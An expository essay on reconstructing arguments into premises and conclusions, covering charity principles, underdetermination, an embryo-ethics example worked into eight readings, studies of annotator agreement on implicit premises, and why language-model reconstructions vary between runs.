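# Interpretive charity and underdetermination when machines reconstruct arguments

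## What it means to reconstruct an argument

Reconstructing an argument means writing out the argument in a passage as an explicit list of premises and a conclusion. Philosophers do this to the texts they criticise, teachers of critical thinking set it as an exercise, and policy analysts use it to find out what the parties to a debate disagree about. Language models now do it too, so anyone can paste an op-ed or a sermon into a chatbot and get its argument back as a numbered list in seconds.

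Such a list is closer to a proposal than a finding, even though it reads as if the reconstructor (the person or system that writes it) had copied it out of the text. Authors leave premises out, use words in more than one sense, and seldom spell out how their sentences connect logically. A reconstructor has to settle all of that, and two careful reconstructors can settle it differently. If the source text is about right and wrong, some of the questions they settle are themselves moral questions.

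### The basic vocabulary

Suppose a friend remarks over breakfast: "Rain is forecast, so take an umbrella." As a reconstruction:

1. The forecast for today is rain.
2. [Whenever the forecast is rain, one ought to take an umbrella.]
3. So you ought to take an umbrella today.

Lines 1 and 2 are premises, the statements that serve as reasons. Line 3 is the conclusion, the statement they support. Brun and Betz point out in *Analysing practical argumentation*, a 2016 chapter on reasoning in policy debates, that being a premise is a role a statement plays, much as being an answer is. The form of a sentence doesn't make it a premise. If the friend defended the forecast by pointing at a barometer, line 1 would become the conclusion of a second argument.

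An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are. Lines 1 and 3 alone fail this test, as one possible situation shows: the forecast is rain, and you are in bed with flu. Adding line 2 back makes the argument valid. The flu case then counts against the truth of line 2 instead of the step from premise to conclusion. The main benefit of the extra line is that it turns a vague worry about whether the conclusion follows into a definite claim that someone can accept or deny.

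Validity is therefore compatible with false premises. An argument that is valid and also has true premises is sound. (Many everyday arguments aim at less than validity. Their premises give strong support to the conclusion without guaranteeing it, and a critic can judge them by that lower standard.)

The friend's remark is an enthymeme, an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion. Line 2 is an implicit premise, and the square brackets show that the friend never said it. Leaving out what listeners can easily fill in is not sloppy, and conversation would be tedious if people didn't do it. But Brun and Betz reserve the term for arguments that a reader can complete with something obvious in the context. If only an outlandish premise would complete the argument, it may be right to judge the argument weak.

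### How a reconstruction differs from a summary

The reconstruction above is longer than the original remark, whereas a summary is usually shorter. Brun and Betz list four operations used in reconstruction: deleting what doesn't contribute to the argument, such as digressions and ornament; reformulating unclear statements; rearranging the pieces into a standard order; and adding what is missing. Even the umbrella argument needed two of these. Line 2 is an addition, and line 3 reformulates a command, which cannot be true or false, as a claim about what you ought to do.

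Someone writing a summary also deletes and rewords, but to give the gist in less space. "My friend thinks I should take an umbrella because of the forecast" is a good summary, even though it leaves the gap in the reasoning. The reconstructor has to write out every step so that somebody can check the inference, which makes the result somewhat different from the original.

How far is easiest to see on a real text. In *Animal Liberation*, Peter Singer puts a dilemma to psychologists who experiment on animals. Either the animal is not like us, in which case there is no reason to do the experiment, or it is like us, in which case we ought not to do to it what we would find outrageous if someone did it to a human being. The sentence ends there, with no conclusion drawn. Brun and Betz supply one. Their version, slightly reworded, is:

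1. Either the animal is not like us or it is.
2. If it is not like us, there is no reason to do the experiment.
3. If it is like us, we ought not to do to it what we would find outrageous if someone did it to a human.
4. [So either there is no reason to do the experiment, or we ought not to do to the animal what we would find outrageous if someone did it to a human.]

Betz and Richardson (2021), in *DeepA2*, a paper that presents a language model trained to reconstruct arguments, adapt the same example and arrive at something much leaner:

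1. If the animal is not like us, it is wrong to perform the experiment.
2. If the animal is like us, it is wrong to perform the experiment.
3. So it is wrong to perform the experiment.

Both reconstructions are valid. The second is in some ways the better argument, because it is short and ends in a plain verdict on the experiment rather than an awkward either/or. But it is less faithful to Singer. He wrote that in his first case there would be no reason for the experiment, and an act can lack a reason without being wrong, such as counting the bricks in my neighbour's wall. The second reconstruction also drops his restriction to experiments that we would find outrageous if performed on a human.

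### Two goals that can conflict

The two versions of Singer differ because a reconstructor has two aims. Brun and Betz describe the work as operating "between two pulls". Reconstruction is interpretation, so it must fit the text's wording and what the reader knows about its context. Brun and Betz call this accuracy; the usual term in the technical papers is faithfulness, and fidelity is another. Reconstruction also aims to set the argument out clearly, evaluate it and find where it could be better. Betz and Richardson turn these pulls into two requirements. A reconstruction should be "systematically correct", which includes being valid, not being circular and having no irrelevant premises. It should also be "exegetically adequate", meaning that it accounts for the original text, for instance because its premises restate parts of it.

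A reconstruction should be faithful to the text and should also be a good argument, and it is easy to satisfy either requirement alone. A numbered list of the author's sentences, in their original order, stays very close to the text but may not be much of an argument. The author may not recognise the best argument you can think of for their conclusion.

Satisfying both is hard because ordinary prose falls short of the standards for a good argument, and every repair departs from the wording. Adding a premise can make an inference valid, but as Brun and Betz note, it always makes the reconstruction somewhat less accurate. If an ambiguous word is kept, the reader may be unable to tell whether the argument is valid, but a more precise word may change what the author meant.

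Brun and Betz hold that balancing the two goals takes judgement and cannot be done by a purely formal procedure, and they expect that in many cases more than one resolution will be plausible. The right balance depends partly on the purpose of the analysis. They borrow from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher a spectrum that runs from "exegetical" analysis, which tries to understand an author's argument as accurately as possible, to "exploitative" analysis, which looks for the best argument that one can build while following the text more or less closely. A historian of philosophy will presumably work near the first end, and a policy adviser looking for the best case for a carbon tax near the second. Betz and Richardson name the trade-off as one major reason for underdetermination, which occurs when more than one reconstruction is defensible given the text and all other evidence about it.

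### Two principles of charity

When an argument can be read in several ways, the usual advice is to be charitable. This advice shares its name with a well-known doctrine in the philosophy of language, and Govier, in *A New Approach to Charity*, suspects that it owes some of its authority to that connection. But the two principles are different, and the arguments for the older doctrine do not support the advice.

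Neil Wilson named the principle of charity in 1958–59, in an article on how names come to refer to things. He imagined a speaker, Charles, who makes five statements about "Caesar". Charles says that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, was addicted to the ablative absolute (a Latin construction), and was married to Boudica. Wilson proposed taking the name to refer to whichever individual makes the most of these statements true. Julius Caesar makes four of them true, so Charles is talking about him and is mistaken about the marriage. Siantonas (2023), in a doctoral thesis on the principle's history, finds that Wilson applied it only to names and similar expressions and offered no direct argument for it.

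W. V. Quine soon applied a version of the principle of charity to a harder case, a linguist translating a wholly unknown language. He argued that if a translation has the speakers constantly contradicting themselves, the linguist is more likely to have made a mistake than to have met a people without logic.

Donald Davidson, in papers of the 1970s, gave charity an even larger role. His interpreter also starts with no knowledge of a stranger's language or beliefs. She cannot work out what he believes without knowing what his words mean, or what his words mean without knowing what he believes. But she can observe which sentences he holds true, and when. Suppose he assents to a sentence whenever it rains. If she assumes that he is generally right about the weather, she can guess that the sentence means it is raining. Without that assumption, the sentence could mean that the sun is out, and he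 could be wrong every time. His behaviour would fit either reading. Davidson therefore concluded that charity is a condition of understanding anyone: "if we want to understand others, we must count them right in most matters". He later called the name a misnomer because the principle has nothing to do with kindness.

In 1973, Richard Grandy proposed the principle of humanity as an amendment to the principle of charity. On his view, an interpreter should assume that a speaker's beliefs and desires are connected to one another and to the world in an intelligible way, and should attribute to the speaker roughly what the interpreter would believe and want in the same circumstances. This leaves more room for honest error than charity does. If a man mistakes last week's newspaper for today's and urges everyone to carry an umbrella under a clear sky, Grandy's interpreter would attribute to him a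 false belief about the forecast, because she would have believed the same thing if she had made his mistake.

The textbook rule for reading arguments concerns something narrower. Stevens, in *Avoiding Toxic Charity in Argumentation*, gives a recent statement of it: interpret the other person's argument as presenting stronger reasons rather than weaker ones, where the wording and the background information make that plausible, even if it goes against your first impression. Brun and Betz treat charity as a presumption that the argument performs well, which evidence can overturn, and as a tie-breaker between equally accurate readings. (How much charity is right is a dispute of its own.)

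There are at least two problems with using Davidson's argument to establish this rule. One, which Govier presses, is that the argument depends on the interpreter starting from total ignorance. A person reading a newspaper column in her own language already knows what nearly all the words mean and what columns are for. She faces a particular difficulty, perhaps over how strongly to take an "every" or a "never", and not the circle between meaning and belief that trapped Davidson's interpreter.

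Davidson's test also requires only that people be right in most matters, and someone who meets that standard can still make a bad argument. Davidson left room for explicable error, and even on the most charitable interpretation available, Wilson's Charles is wrong about Boudica. Both versions of Singer's dilemma credit him with many true beliefs about animals, laboratories and people. Both therefore pass Davidson's test, so we can't use it to choose between them.

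The people who teach the textbook rule defend it on different grounds from Davidson's. Govier quotes a classic account by Michael Scriven, who appeals to fairness towards the writer and to efficiency, since if a critic attacks a weak reading, the arguer can reword it slightly to meet the objection. Those may be good reasons, but a critic who ignores them and is unfair or wastes his time may still have understood the text perfectly well.

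Not everyone accepts such a clean separation. Cuevas Alvear and Jiménez (2025), in *Dialectic, Argumentation and the Principle of Charity*, argue that Davidson's principle is a necessary condition for meaningful disagreement and so is never optional in argumentation. That seems plausible, since two people who shared no beliefs about embryos could hardly disagree about whether it is wrong to destroy one. But Cuevas Alvear and Jiménez also grant that the principle is not sufficient for an analyst to choose between opposite theses in a discussion, and it seems no more useful for choosing between two reconstructions of an author whom everybody already understands. Quine's point about likelihood is more useful here. A competent writer probably did not mean something silly, which is a reason to prefer the sensible reading. That reason concerns fidelity to what the writer meant, so it favours the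 stronger argument only where that is also the likelier meaning.

### Why a language model's reconstructions vary

A language model writes a reconstruction one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and everything written so far, and the program running it picks one, usually with some randomness. Early picks constrain later ones, so a list that opens with "It is wrong to kill" leads toward a different argument from one that opens with "If it is wrong to kill". Running the same prompt again may therefore produce a different reconstruction. Rewording the prompt changes the probabilities themselves, sometimes for an obvious reason (a request for "the strongest version" is different from a request for "the author's argument") and sometimes because of a change in phrasing that a human reader would consider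 insignificant. Turning off the randomness makes repeated runs much more alike, but it doesn't show that the resulting reconstruction is the best reading. The model also has no separate stage for listing the defensible readings and comparing them, unless the prompt or the surrounding software adds one. Variation between runs is thus a poor measure of underdetermination, because a model may give several reconstructions of a text that supports only one, or keep repeating a single reconstruction when the text supports others.

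### Why the choice matters

People mostly want reconstructions so they can decide whether to accept an argument, and an objection can defeat one reconstruction but not another. In the umbrella example, the friend's seven words fit at least two reconstructions. In the first, the unstated thought is that whatever the forecasters predict will happen, and that one ought to take an umbrella if it is going to rain. "Forecasters are often wrong" is a serious objection to this version. In the second, the thought is that a forecast of rain means a fair chance of rain, and that a fair chance is reason enough to take an umbrella. The same objection does not defeat this version, because forecasters can be wrong quite often and there can still be a fair chance of rain when they predict it.

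The umbrella example's pattern also appears in arguments about serious subjects. Betz and Richardson discuss a two-sentence text that claims destroying human embryos is unethical and supports this by stressing that it is wrong to intentionally kill innocent human beings. They give two reconstructions and call them equally legitimate. In the first, the premises are that killing innocent human beings is impermissible and that the human embryo is an innocent human being. In the second, the premises are that killing innocent human beings is wrong and that, if it is, then killing a human embryo is wrong too.

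Suppose a critic argues that a five-day-old embryo is not yet a human being. If she is right, a premise of the first reconstruction is false and the argument is unsound. The second reconstruction does not contain that premise, so she would have to show that its "if" statement is false, and a defender might support that statement in another way, such as by appealing to what the embryo would become. Both reconstructions also omit the word "intentionally", which appears in the original text. A driver may kill an innocent person in an unforeseeable accident and do nothing wrong. This counterexample refutes a premise in each reconstruction as worded, but it does not refute anything in the original. Someone who has seen only the reconstruction cannot tell that the objection does not apply to the original.

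## Mapping the readings a text allows

The embryo text is short enough that one can list nearly everything a reconstructor has to decide about it. It contains only the conclusion about destroying embryos and a report that the most basic argument "just stresses that it is wrong to intentionally kill innocent human beings", so the reconstructor has to supply the rest of any reconstruction.

### Six decisions about two sentences

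The reconstructor has to find the premises first. Betz and Richardson mark the clause about killing as the only stated reason and the claim about embryos as the conclusion, and they treat the words in between as signposts. Those words still matter, because a writer may report an argument without accepting it. Betz and Richardson adapted the text from Andrew Siegel's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Ethics of Stem Cell Research*. Siegel presents the argument as the central one that opponents of the research use, then works through the objections to it. Listing its premises as Siegel's own beliefs would go beyond what he wrote.

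Some of the words are also ambiguous. "Human being" can mean a member of a species or a being with a certain moral standing, and the choice matters greatly to the argument. Anyone reconstructing the argument must also decide whether "destroy" means "kill", because the text's conclusion is about destroying embryos and its premise is about killing. Both published reconstructions use "kill" throughout. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Siegel describes people who hold that if a couple has already decided to discard an embryo, a researcher who takes cells from it causes only the manner of its death. They could accept every line about killing and still deny that this researcher kills the embryo.

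In the text, the generalisation about innocent human beings contains neither "all" nor "usually", while Betz and Richardson's formal version has "all". A doctor who gives a lethal injection to a dying patient who begs for it intentionally kills an innocent human being, and many people think that some such doctors do nothing wrong. Those people can accept the generalisation with "usually" but not with "all". The conclusion can also be read more or less broadly. "The human embryo" covers about eight weeks of development, while researchers derive stem cells around the fifth day, so a critic may accept the conclusion for older embryos and deny it for those in the laboratory.

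Choosing "usually" also affects whether the inference is deductive. If killing innocent human beings is usually wrong, and an embryo is one, it doesn't follow that killing an embryo is wrong. At best there is a presumption that it is, which holds until somebody shows that embryos are an exception. Walton and Reed (2005), in *Argumentation schemes and enthymemes*, studied a selection of incomplete arguments and concluded that deductive tools work best for some, while defeasible patterns of reasoning, whose conclusions can be overturned by new information, work better for others. A reconstructor who insists on validity will write "all" and may attribute to the author a much stronger claim than she made.

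Logical form is a separate choice. In the general-rule form, every F is G and every H is F, so every H is G, where F stands for innocent human beings, G for things that one must not kill, and H for human embryos. The other form is modus ponens: if p then q; p; so q. Here p and q stand for whole sentences, so the argument's validity doesn't depend on what is inside them.

The last decision is which premises are missing. The chapter *The Problem of Missing Premises* describes three kinds of implicit assumption that Robert Ennis distinguished in 1982. A gap-filler makes the conclusion follow from what the arguer said, as "the embryo is an innocent human being" does. A backup supports a stated premise, for instance a religious doctrine that explains why killing the innocent is wrong. A presupposition must hold for a premise to make sense, such as that there are innocent human beings to kill.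 A reconstructor normally needs only the gap-fillers, but one who adds all three kinds can produce a list several times as long from the same two sentences without misreading them.

### Eight versions of one argument

Three of these choices are enough to show how quickly the readings multiply. They are the logical form, the sense of "human being", and whether to keep the word "intentionally", which both of Betz and Richardson's reconstructions drop. In the general-rule form, with the optional word in round brackets and the unstated premise in square ones:

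1. It is wrong to (intentionally) kill innocent human beings.
2. [The human embryo is an innocent human being.]
3. So it is wrong to (intentionally) kill the human embryo.

In the modus ponens form:

1. It is wrong to (intentionally) kill innocent human beings.
2. [If it is wrong to (intentionally) kill innocent human beings, then it is wrong to (intentionally) kill a human embryo.]
3. So it is wrong to (intentionally) kill a human embryo.

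A human being in the biological sense is a living organism of the species *Homo sapiens*, and in the moral sense is a being with a right not to be killed. Three choices with two options each give eight versions.

| Logical form | "Human being" | "Intentionally" | Where the main moral dispute falls | Does line 1 condemn blameless accidents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | Biological | Kept | Line 1 | No |
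| General rule | Biological | Dropped | Line 1 | Yes |
| General rule | Moral | Kept | Line 2 | No |
| General rule | Moral | Dropped | Line 2 | Yes |
| Modus ponens | Biological | Kept | Line 1 | No |
| Modus ponens | Biological | Dropped | Line 1 | Yes |
| Modus ponens | Moral | Kept | Line 2 | No |
| Modus ponens | Moral | Dropped | Line 2 | Yes |

On the biological sense, line 1 makes the moral claim, that belonging to the species gives a being a right to life. Siegel reports the main reason for doubting this in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Readers of Kafka and Orwell readily grant the standing of persons to insects and pigs that think as we do, which suggests that mental capacities matter and species does not. The main difficulty for that view is that young infants lack those capacities. Line 2 then depends on when an organism begins. Some philosophers hold that the early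 embryo is a bundle of cells that don't work together as one organism until around day 16. Their critics reply that by day five some of the embryo's cells have formed an outer layer and others an inner mass, which requires coordination. Siegel treats how much coordination is enough as a metaphysical question that the biological facts leave open.

Read in the moral sense, line 1 is close to a truism, since hardly anyone thinks it is fine to intentionally kill an innocent being who has a right to life. The whole dispute is then about line 2. A critic who focuses on the biology of twinning would miss that dispute, because she could win her argument without settling whether the embryo has a right to life.

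The argument is most persuasive when a reader mixes the senses. Line 1 sounds obviously true in the moral sense, and line 2 sounds fairly safe in the biological one. But when the definitions replace the phrase, the gap reappears: it is wrong to kill innocent beings who have a right to life, and the embryo is an innocent organism of our species, so it is wrong to kill the embryo. That is invalid, and logicians call the mistake equivocation. The missing premise is that every organism of the species has a right to life, which is what the two sides disagree about. Using modus ponens doesn't fix this, because the phrase occurs in line 1 and again after the "if" in line 2, and the inference fails if its meaning changes between them.

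"Intentionally" raises a different problem, because it appears in the text's premise but not in its conclusion. If a reconstructor follows the wording exactly and uses the general-rule form, the argument is invalid. For example, if a freezer at a fertility clinic fails and destroys forty embryos, the premises don't imply that this is wrong, because nobody intended it, but the conclusion does. A reconstructor can repair the argument by adding a premise that the destruction at issue is always intentional killing, or by narrowing the conclusion to match the premise, as in the table's four "kept" versions. The modus ponens form needs no such repair, because "If it is wrong to intentionally kill innocent human beings, then it is wrong to destroy human embryos" gives a valid argument even though only its first half mentions intention.

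Reading the generalisation as "usually" instead of "all" would add eight candidates to the first eight, though none of the new general-rule candidates would be deductively valid. Of the first eight, the four that drop "intentionally" are weaker because they fit the text's wording less well.

### Why validity can't decide between them

All eight versions are valid if "human being" has the same sense throughout, but validity is easy to achieve. Line 2 of the modus ponens form is an associated conditional, the premise that if the other premises are true, the conclusion is true. Adding such a premise makes any argument valid.

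In the 1996 article *Charity and the Reiteration Problem for Enthymemes*, Jacquette illustrates this with an argument that nobody would take seriously: roses are red, so violets are blue. Adding the premise "if roses are red, then violets are blue" makes the argument valid. It may also be sound, because logicians usually count an "if" statement as false only when its first half is true and its second half is false, and Jacquette takes both halves to be true here. The argument isn't circular either, because no premise restates the conclusion. So requiring a reconstruction to be valid, sound and non-circular doesn't rule out this argument.

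Asking for the most plausible premise makes things worse. Suppose some premise A, together with the stated premises P, guarantees the conclusion C. Then whenever A is true, C is true if P is, which means that A entails "if P then C". A statement can't be more probable than something it entails, so

Pr(A) ≤ Pr(if P then C)

for every gap-filler A that works. The associated conditional is therefore the weakest premise that makes the argument valid, and no other premise that does so is more likely to be true. In the embryo case, "the embryo is an innocent human being" could be false while the conditional was true for some other reason, but not the other way round. Jacquette quotes Michael Burke making the point about weakness in 1985, and Gerald Massey complaining ten years earlier that the trouble with the principle of charity is that "it works too well". A reconstructor who follows the sensible-sounding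 instruction to add the most plausible premise that makes the argument valid can give this same answer for every text.

Associated conditionals shouldn't be banned, because sometimes one of them really is the missing premise. A father who announced at breakfast that there would be no television if the vase got broken may say at six o'clock, "You broke the vase, so no television." He is relying on the conditional he announced, not on a general law about vases. Jacquette gives the case of scholars who find a letter in which the author states the conditional outright. He proposes permitting these premises but ranking them below every plausible premise that does more than restate the inference, unless outside evidence eliminates the others.

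By that rule, Betz and Richardson's general-rule reconstruction is preferable to the one that adds only the conditional, other things being equal, although they call the two equally legitimate. Adding only the conditional does carry almost no risk of misattribution, since anyone who offers P as a reason for C presumably accepts that C is true if P is. But it leaves a critic nothing to examine except the inference she was already unsure about.

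Jacquette's example also shows that a missing premise is only one way to explain a gap in an argument. In Dumas's novel *The Black Tulip*, a school of tulip-fanciers reasons that to despise flowers is to offend God, that the offence grows with the beauty of the flower, and that the tulip is the most beautiful flower. They conclude that whoever despises tulips offends God beyond measure. The premises support only the greatest offence possible from despising a flower, which might be modest. Jacquette considers adding a premise that the most beautiful flower is beautiful beyond measure, or strengthening the premise about tulips to the same effect. He prefers to read "beyond measure" as exaggeration and weaken the conclusion. Once he includes a further step in the novel, about condemning everyone who doesn't grow tulips, he has eight expansions to compare, and he accepts that other critics would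 rank them differently.

### Three proposed remedies

One remedy is to require a premise more general than the argument it completes. For *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) had people write out the missing parts of arguments in tweets. Their guidelines exclude conditionals that only restate the inference without making a substantive generalisation. In one tweet, a woman got sick from the very thing she was vaccinated against, "ergo, its not a classic vaccine". A bare conditional would apply only to her. Pastor and Oostdijk supply a claim about anyone who gets sick that way, which a reader can test. Flu vaccines count against it, since plenty of vaccinated people catch flu.

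This requirement handles the roses case, because only a very odd law would connect the colour of one flower with the colour of another, and nobody has a reason to believe such a law. In the embryo case, though, the law behind the conditional could be about any living human organism, anything with a human genome, or anything that could develop into a reasoning adult. Someone who accepts the last of these may have to protect skin cells as well, since cloning could in principle turn one into a mature human being. Opponents of the research answer that an embryo, unlike a skin cell, has the power to develop by itself. The requirement forces the reconstructor to choose a law, but the text doesn't indicate which one. It also gives the wrong result for the father and the vase.

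A second proposal is that the added premise should fit a recognised argumentation scheme, one of the stock patterns of everyday reasoning that Douglas Walton and others have catalogued. Pastor and Oostdijk rely mainly on this. They call the demand for validity "nearly vacuous" on its own and use it only to check that no step is missing. The scheme limits what an annotator may add. For example, one tweet concludes that a claim about the Covid vaccine had no proof behind it because an official called Birx said so. This follows the scheme of argument from position to know, in which a source is in a position to know about a subject and asserts something about it, so it is true. The missing premise is therefore "Birx is in a position to know about vaccines", which a sceptic can dispute.

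Schemes work well when the slots are that definite. They constrain the reading less when several schemes fit or when a label is loose. In one of Pastor and Oostdijk's examples of good annotation, a person refuses the Covid vaccine because they want to have children some day. The annotation gives "vaccines cause infertility" as the missing premise and argument from sign as the scheme, but argument from bad consequences seems to fit at least as well. The embryo text could be an argument from classification (the embryo belongs to a protected kind) or from analogy (it is like an infant in the ways that matter), and the missing premises would differ. Pastor and Oostdijk count the choice of scheme among the sources of legitimate variation.

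Parsimony is the third candidate. In *No More Charity, Please!* Paglieri (2007) argues that people leave premises out to save scarce resources, and that interpreters should approach enthymemes with this in mind rather than with charity. Paglieri and Woods (2011) develop the idea in *Enthymematic parsimony*, arguing that an interpreter wants valuable information for a reasonable amount of effort and has no special urge to be nice to the speaker.

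Paglieri and Woods have the interpreter weigh effort against the value of what she learns. This counts against the associated conditional, which she can write down without thinking about the subject, but from which she learns only that the speaker thinks the conclusion follows, which she already knew. Parsimony in this sense seems to favour "the embryo is an innocent human being", which is short and informative. But the wording and the effort are the same whether "human being" is meant in the biological or the moral sense. Parsimony, generality and schemes can each exclude the roses, but a reader can't use any of them to determine which sense the author had in mind.

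### Whether there is a fact to find

Two readings may survive all this because the author meant one and the reader can't tell which, because the author never decided between them, or because there is no fact about which is right. A rough way to tell these cases apart is to imagine asking the author and getting an honest answer. Remembering what she meant would suggest the first case, and having to make up her mind on the spot would suggest the second. In the third case, there is nobody whose answer would settle the question.

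Missing evidence is the easiest of these problems to deal with, as with the embryo text. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Siegel states the argument in full. He includes "intentionally" in both the premise and the conclusion, and he states the premise that the embryo is an innocent human being, which the two-sentence text leaves out. He then asks whether the embryo is a human being and, separately, whether belonging to the species would give it a right to life if it is one. Those can be separate questions only if "human being" has its biological sense. So only one of the eight versions fits Siegel's presentation, the one that uses the general rule, takes "human being" in the biological sense and keeps "intentionally". The text was not underdetermined in those three respects, and only seemed so when the two sentences were read alone. Betz and Richardson acknowledge that their framework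 uses short texts cut off from their context, so it offers no way to check an added premise against the author's wider convictions.

The case is different when an author never settled which meaning she intended. Suppose a woman writes to a newspaper that embryos are human beings and that killing them is therefore wrong. She may never have asked herself whether "human beings" referred to a species or a moral standing. If she switched between the two in earlier letters, that would be good evidence that she hadn't decided. She can decide when a journalist calls her, but her answer shows what she accepts now, and it would be a mistake to treat it as what she meant in the letter.

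Sometimes there is no fact about which reading is correct. If "the most basic argument" against embryo research belongs to everyone who uses it, no single reading is correct for all of them. Some reason from the species, others from moral standing, and a good many have presumably not thought about the difference. A survey could usefully establish how many people hold each reading, but that wouldn't make the majority's reading the argument. Even with one speaker, there may be no fact about the argument's logical form. When the friend at breakfast said to take an umbrella, everything that went through her head could have been the same whether she was applying a rule about all rainy forecasts or a conditional about today. More evidence about her wouldn't help, so the reconstructor has to choose the form that suits the purpose of the reconstruction.

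Jacquette argues that we have no direct access to authors' intentions and often don't know who the author was, so usually the best we can do is add whatever we would want to assert if the argument were ours. That is too pessimistic for an author like Siegel, who left several pages of explanation, and Jacquette does let outside evidence of that sort override his ranking. He also quotes David Hitchcock's advice that someone evaluating an argument should look for an assumption on which it depends, whether or not the arguer had it in mind. That advice suits the newspaper letter quite well, since a critic can ask what its argument depends on without claiming to know what the writer thought.

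### How far people agree

When people fill the gaps in an argument independently, they produce different premises, as one would expect when a text allows so many readings, though the studies measure this less directly than one would like.

The closest thing to a direct test is Boltužić and Šnajder (2016), *Fill the Gap! Analyzing Implicit Premises between Claims from Online Debates*. They used 500 pairs of claims from online debates about marijuana, gay rights, abortion and Barack Obama, each pairing a user's claim with a standard claim that earlier annotators had matched to it. Three people then wrote the premises that would lead from one to the other, with no further instructions. The three averaged 3.6, 2.6 and 2.0 premises per gap, and their sets of premises shared on average only 32% of their words. One person judged that 14.5% of the pairs didn't match at all, while another judged that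 1.2% didn't. In one pair, a user had joked that marijuana-induced paranoia would bring on World War III, and an earlier annotator had matched this to the claim that legalisation causes crime. One person filled the gap with six premises, including "Paranoia causes war" and "Aggression is a crime", while another wrote a single sentence about paranoia leading to crime.

Word overlap exaggerates the disagreement, since two people can put the same thought in different words. The design probably exaggerates it too, because the two claims in a pair came from different people, and Boltužić and Šnajder say they could not recover the premises the original writers had in mind. Still, paraphrase does not explain the difference between 3.6 premises and 2.0.

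Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018), in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, tried to get around this variance. They started from 5,000 reader comments on *New York Times* debates and processed them in eight rounds of crowdsourcing. Crowd workers were asked for a premise that would turn the author's reason into support for the opposite claim, and that premise was then reversed. One commenter wanted to ban declawing because cats need their claws for defence. "Most house cats don't face enemies" would turn that reason against a ban, so the recovered premise was "most house cats face enemies". This produced 1,970 arguments, each with a right and a wrong premise to choose from. When 173 people each answered ten questions from a sample of 100, they chose correctly 79.8% of the time on average. Those with extensive training in reasoning averaged 90.9%.

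Those figures are high for recognising a premise, but they are little evidence of agreement in producing one. The wrong option always supports the opposite claim, so participants never have to choose between two premises that both support the author. Yet Habernal and colleagues mention another candidate premise for the same argument, that declawing would be against nature, which would lead to a different debate about cats. They report moderate agreement on which side a comment took (0.58, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) and on which passages gave reasons (0.51, on a similar scale), but no agreement figure for the written premises.

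The most thorough study so far, by Pastor and Oostdijk, covers 1,482 tweets about Covid and immigration. At least three people from a team of five annotated each tweet independently, and two validators reviewed the results. The annotators had attended a session on argumentation theory and practised on a training batch. They decided whether a tweet had a missing premise, a missing conclusion or neither, and wrote out the argument. Excluding a reference set that all five annotated, pooled agreement on the three labels was 0.453 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.516 for the simpler question of whether anything was missing. The three-label figure ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 across batches, which Pastor and Oostdijk attribute mostly to who annotated each batch.

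Some of that disagreement is error. The annotators found more than two hours of this work a day "excruciating" and reported that their quality dropped afterwards. Pastor and Oostdijk therefore separate inconsistency, which comes from fatigue and difficulty, from genuine disagreement between careful readers, and only the latter is evidence of underdetermination. Agreement can also mislead. As Pastor and Oostdijk developed the guidelines, they required annotators to write out the argument's structure and then narrowed the range of missing content that counted. Over those three rounds, agreement on whether anything was missing rose from 0.018 to 0.454, because the guidelines had settled some of the choices beforehand and not because the tweets had become clearer. Agreement later fell to 0.310 in a round where one annotator's work was erratic.

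All these alpha values measure agreement on labels, not on the content of the premises. In one tweet, the writer complains about false data behind the recommendation of Covid vaccines for children, and about socialist control. One annotator supplied the premise that if the authorities get caught using false data, it is an outrage and something must be done. Another supplied the premise that manipulating data while suppressing scrutiny serves a control agenda rather than public health. A third thought nothing was missing. Someone could accept the first premise and consider the second a conspiracy theory, but the two annotators who wrote them count as agreeing that something was missing.

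## Choosing between a stronger argument and a faithful one

When careful readers fill the gaps in a text differently, the text alone doesn't determine which version to use. The textbook rule of charity favours the stronger version, but argumentation theorists have disagreed since the 1970s about how much stronger that version may be, and by whose standards its strength should be judged.

Suppose an aunt writes to her niece: "You can't sell your grandmother's ring. She gave it to you, and you don't sell presents." She leaves so little out that a faithful reconstruction is easy:

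1. Your grandmother gave you the ring as a present.
2. One ought not to sell presents.
3. So you ought not to sell the ring.

Line 2 is the problem. A couple who get two toasters at their wedding can sell one without doing anything wrong, and the aunt would presumably agree. A reconstructor can keep line 2, which is faithful to what the aunt wrote but makes the argument easy to refute, or replace it with a claim about heirlooms that she didn't make.

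### Strong and moderate charity

Michael Scriven favours the stronger argument. In his 1976 textbook *Reasoning*, he tells critics to reword a passage slightly, if need be, so that it means what a sensible person would more likely have meant. He adds that this doesn't excuse people entirely, since most of us do make mistakes. Ralph Johnson, quoted in Lewiński's *The Paradox of Charity*, still thought the advice went too far ("Benefit of the doubt, si; whitewash, no!"), because critics would end up deleting reasoning merely because it was obviously bad.

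In *A New Approach to Charity*, Govier distinguishes three things Scriven could have meant by charity. Truistic charity means reading carefully, with attention to irony and context, and nobody objects to it. Strong charity means making the argument as good as possible, even when the wording counts against that reading. Moderate charity, which Govier defends, means choosing the reading with the most plausible argument, but only when the wording and other evidence support several readings equally. She reports that textbooks still mostly teach the strong principle, and that people who recommend "steelmanning" (building the best version of an opponent's view before answering it) make the same presumptions.

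Two of Govier's examples show how moderate charity works. One writer opposes licensing cats and remarks that you can no more license cats than the wind. Govier leaves out the wind because nothing shows that the writer meant it as a serious analogy, and the argument that owners will resist the cost and the loss of their freedom is decent without it. Another writer calls Calgary an unfriendly city because people at its zoo were unfriendly to him. Govier keeps this hasty inference, since the word "because" is good evidence that he made it. With the aunt's two sentences, a moderately charitable reader could perhaps soften line 2 to "as a rule", because people seldom mean such maxims without exception. The same reader doesn't yet have much justification for adding anything about heirlooms.

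Govier concedes that the account needs more detail. Evidence rarely favours two readings equally, and she leaves open whether a reading with bad premises and good reasoning is better than one with good premises and bad reasoning. Lewiński illustrates that choice with "Don't trust him, he's a liar." If "liar" means anyone who has ever told a lie, the premise is easy to defend but is hardly a reason to distrust him. If it means someone who lies habitually, the reasoning is good but the premise needs much more proof. Some theorists also call a bolder claim "stronger". If someone won't go out with a man because "mathematicians are so boring", the bolder reading is that all mathematicians are boring, and the more defensible one is that some are. Lewiński reasonably treats the more defensible reading as the charitable one.

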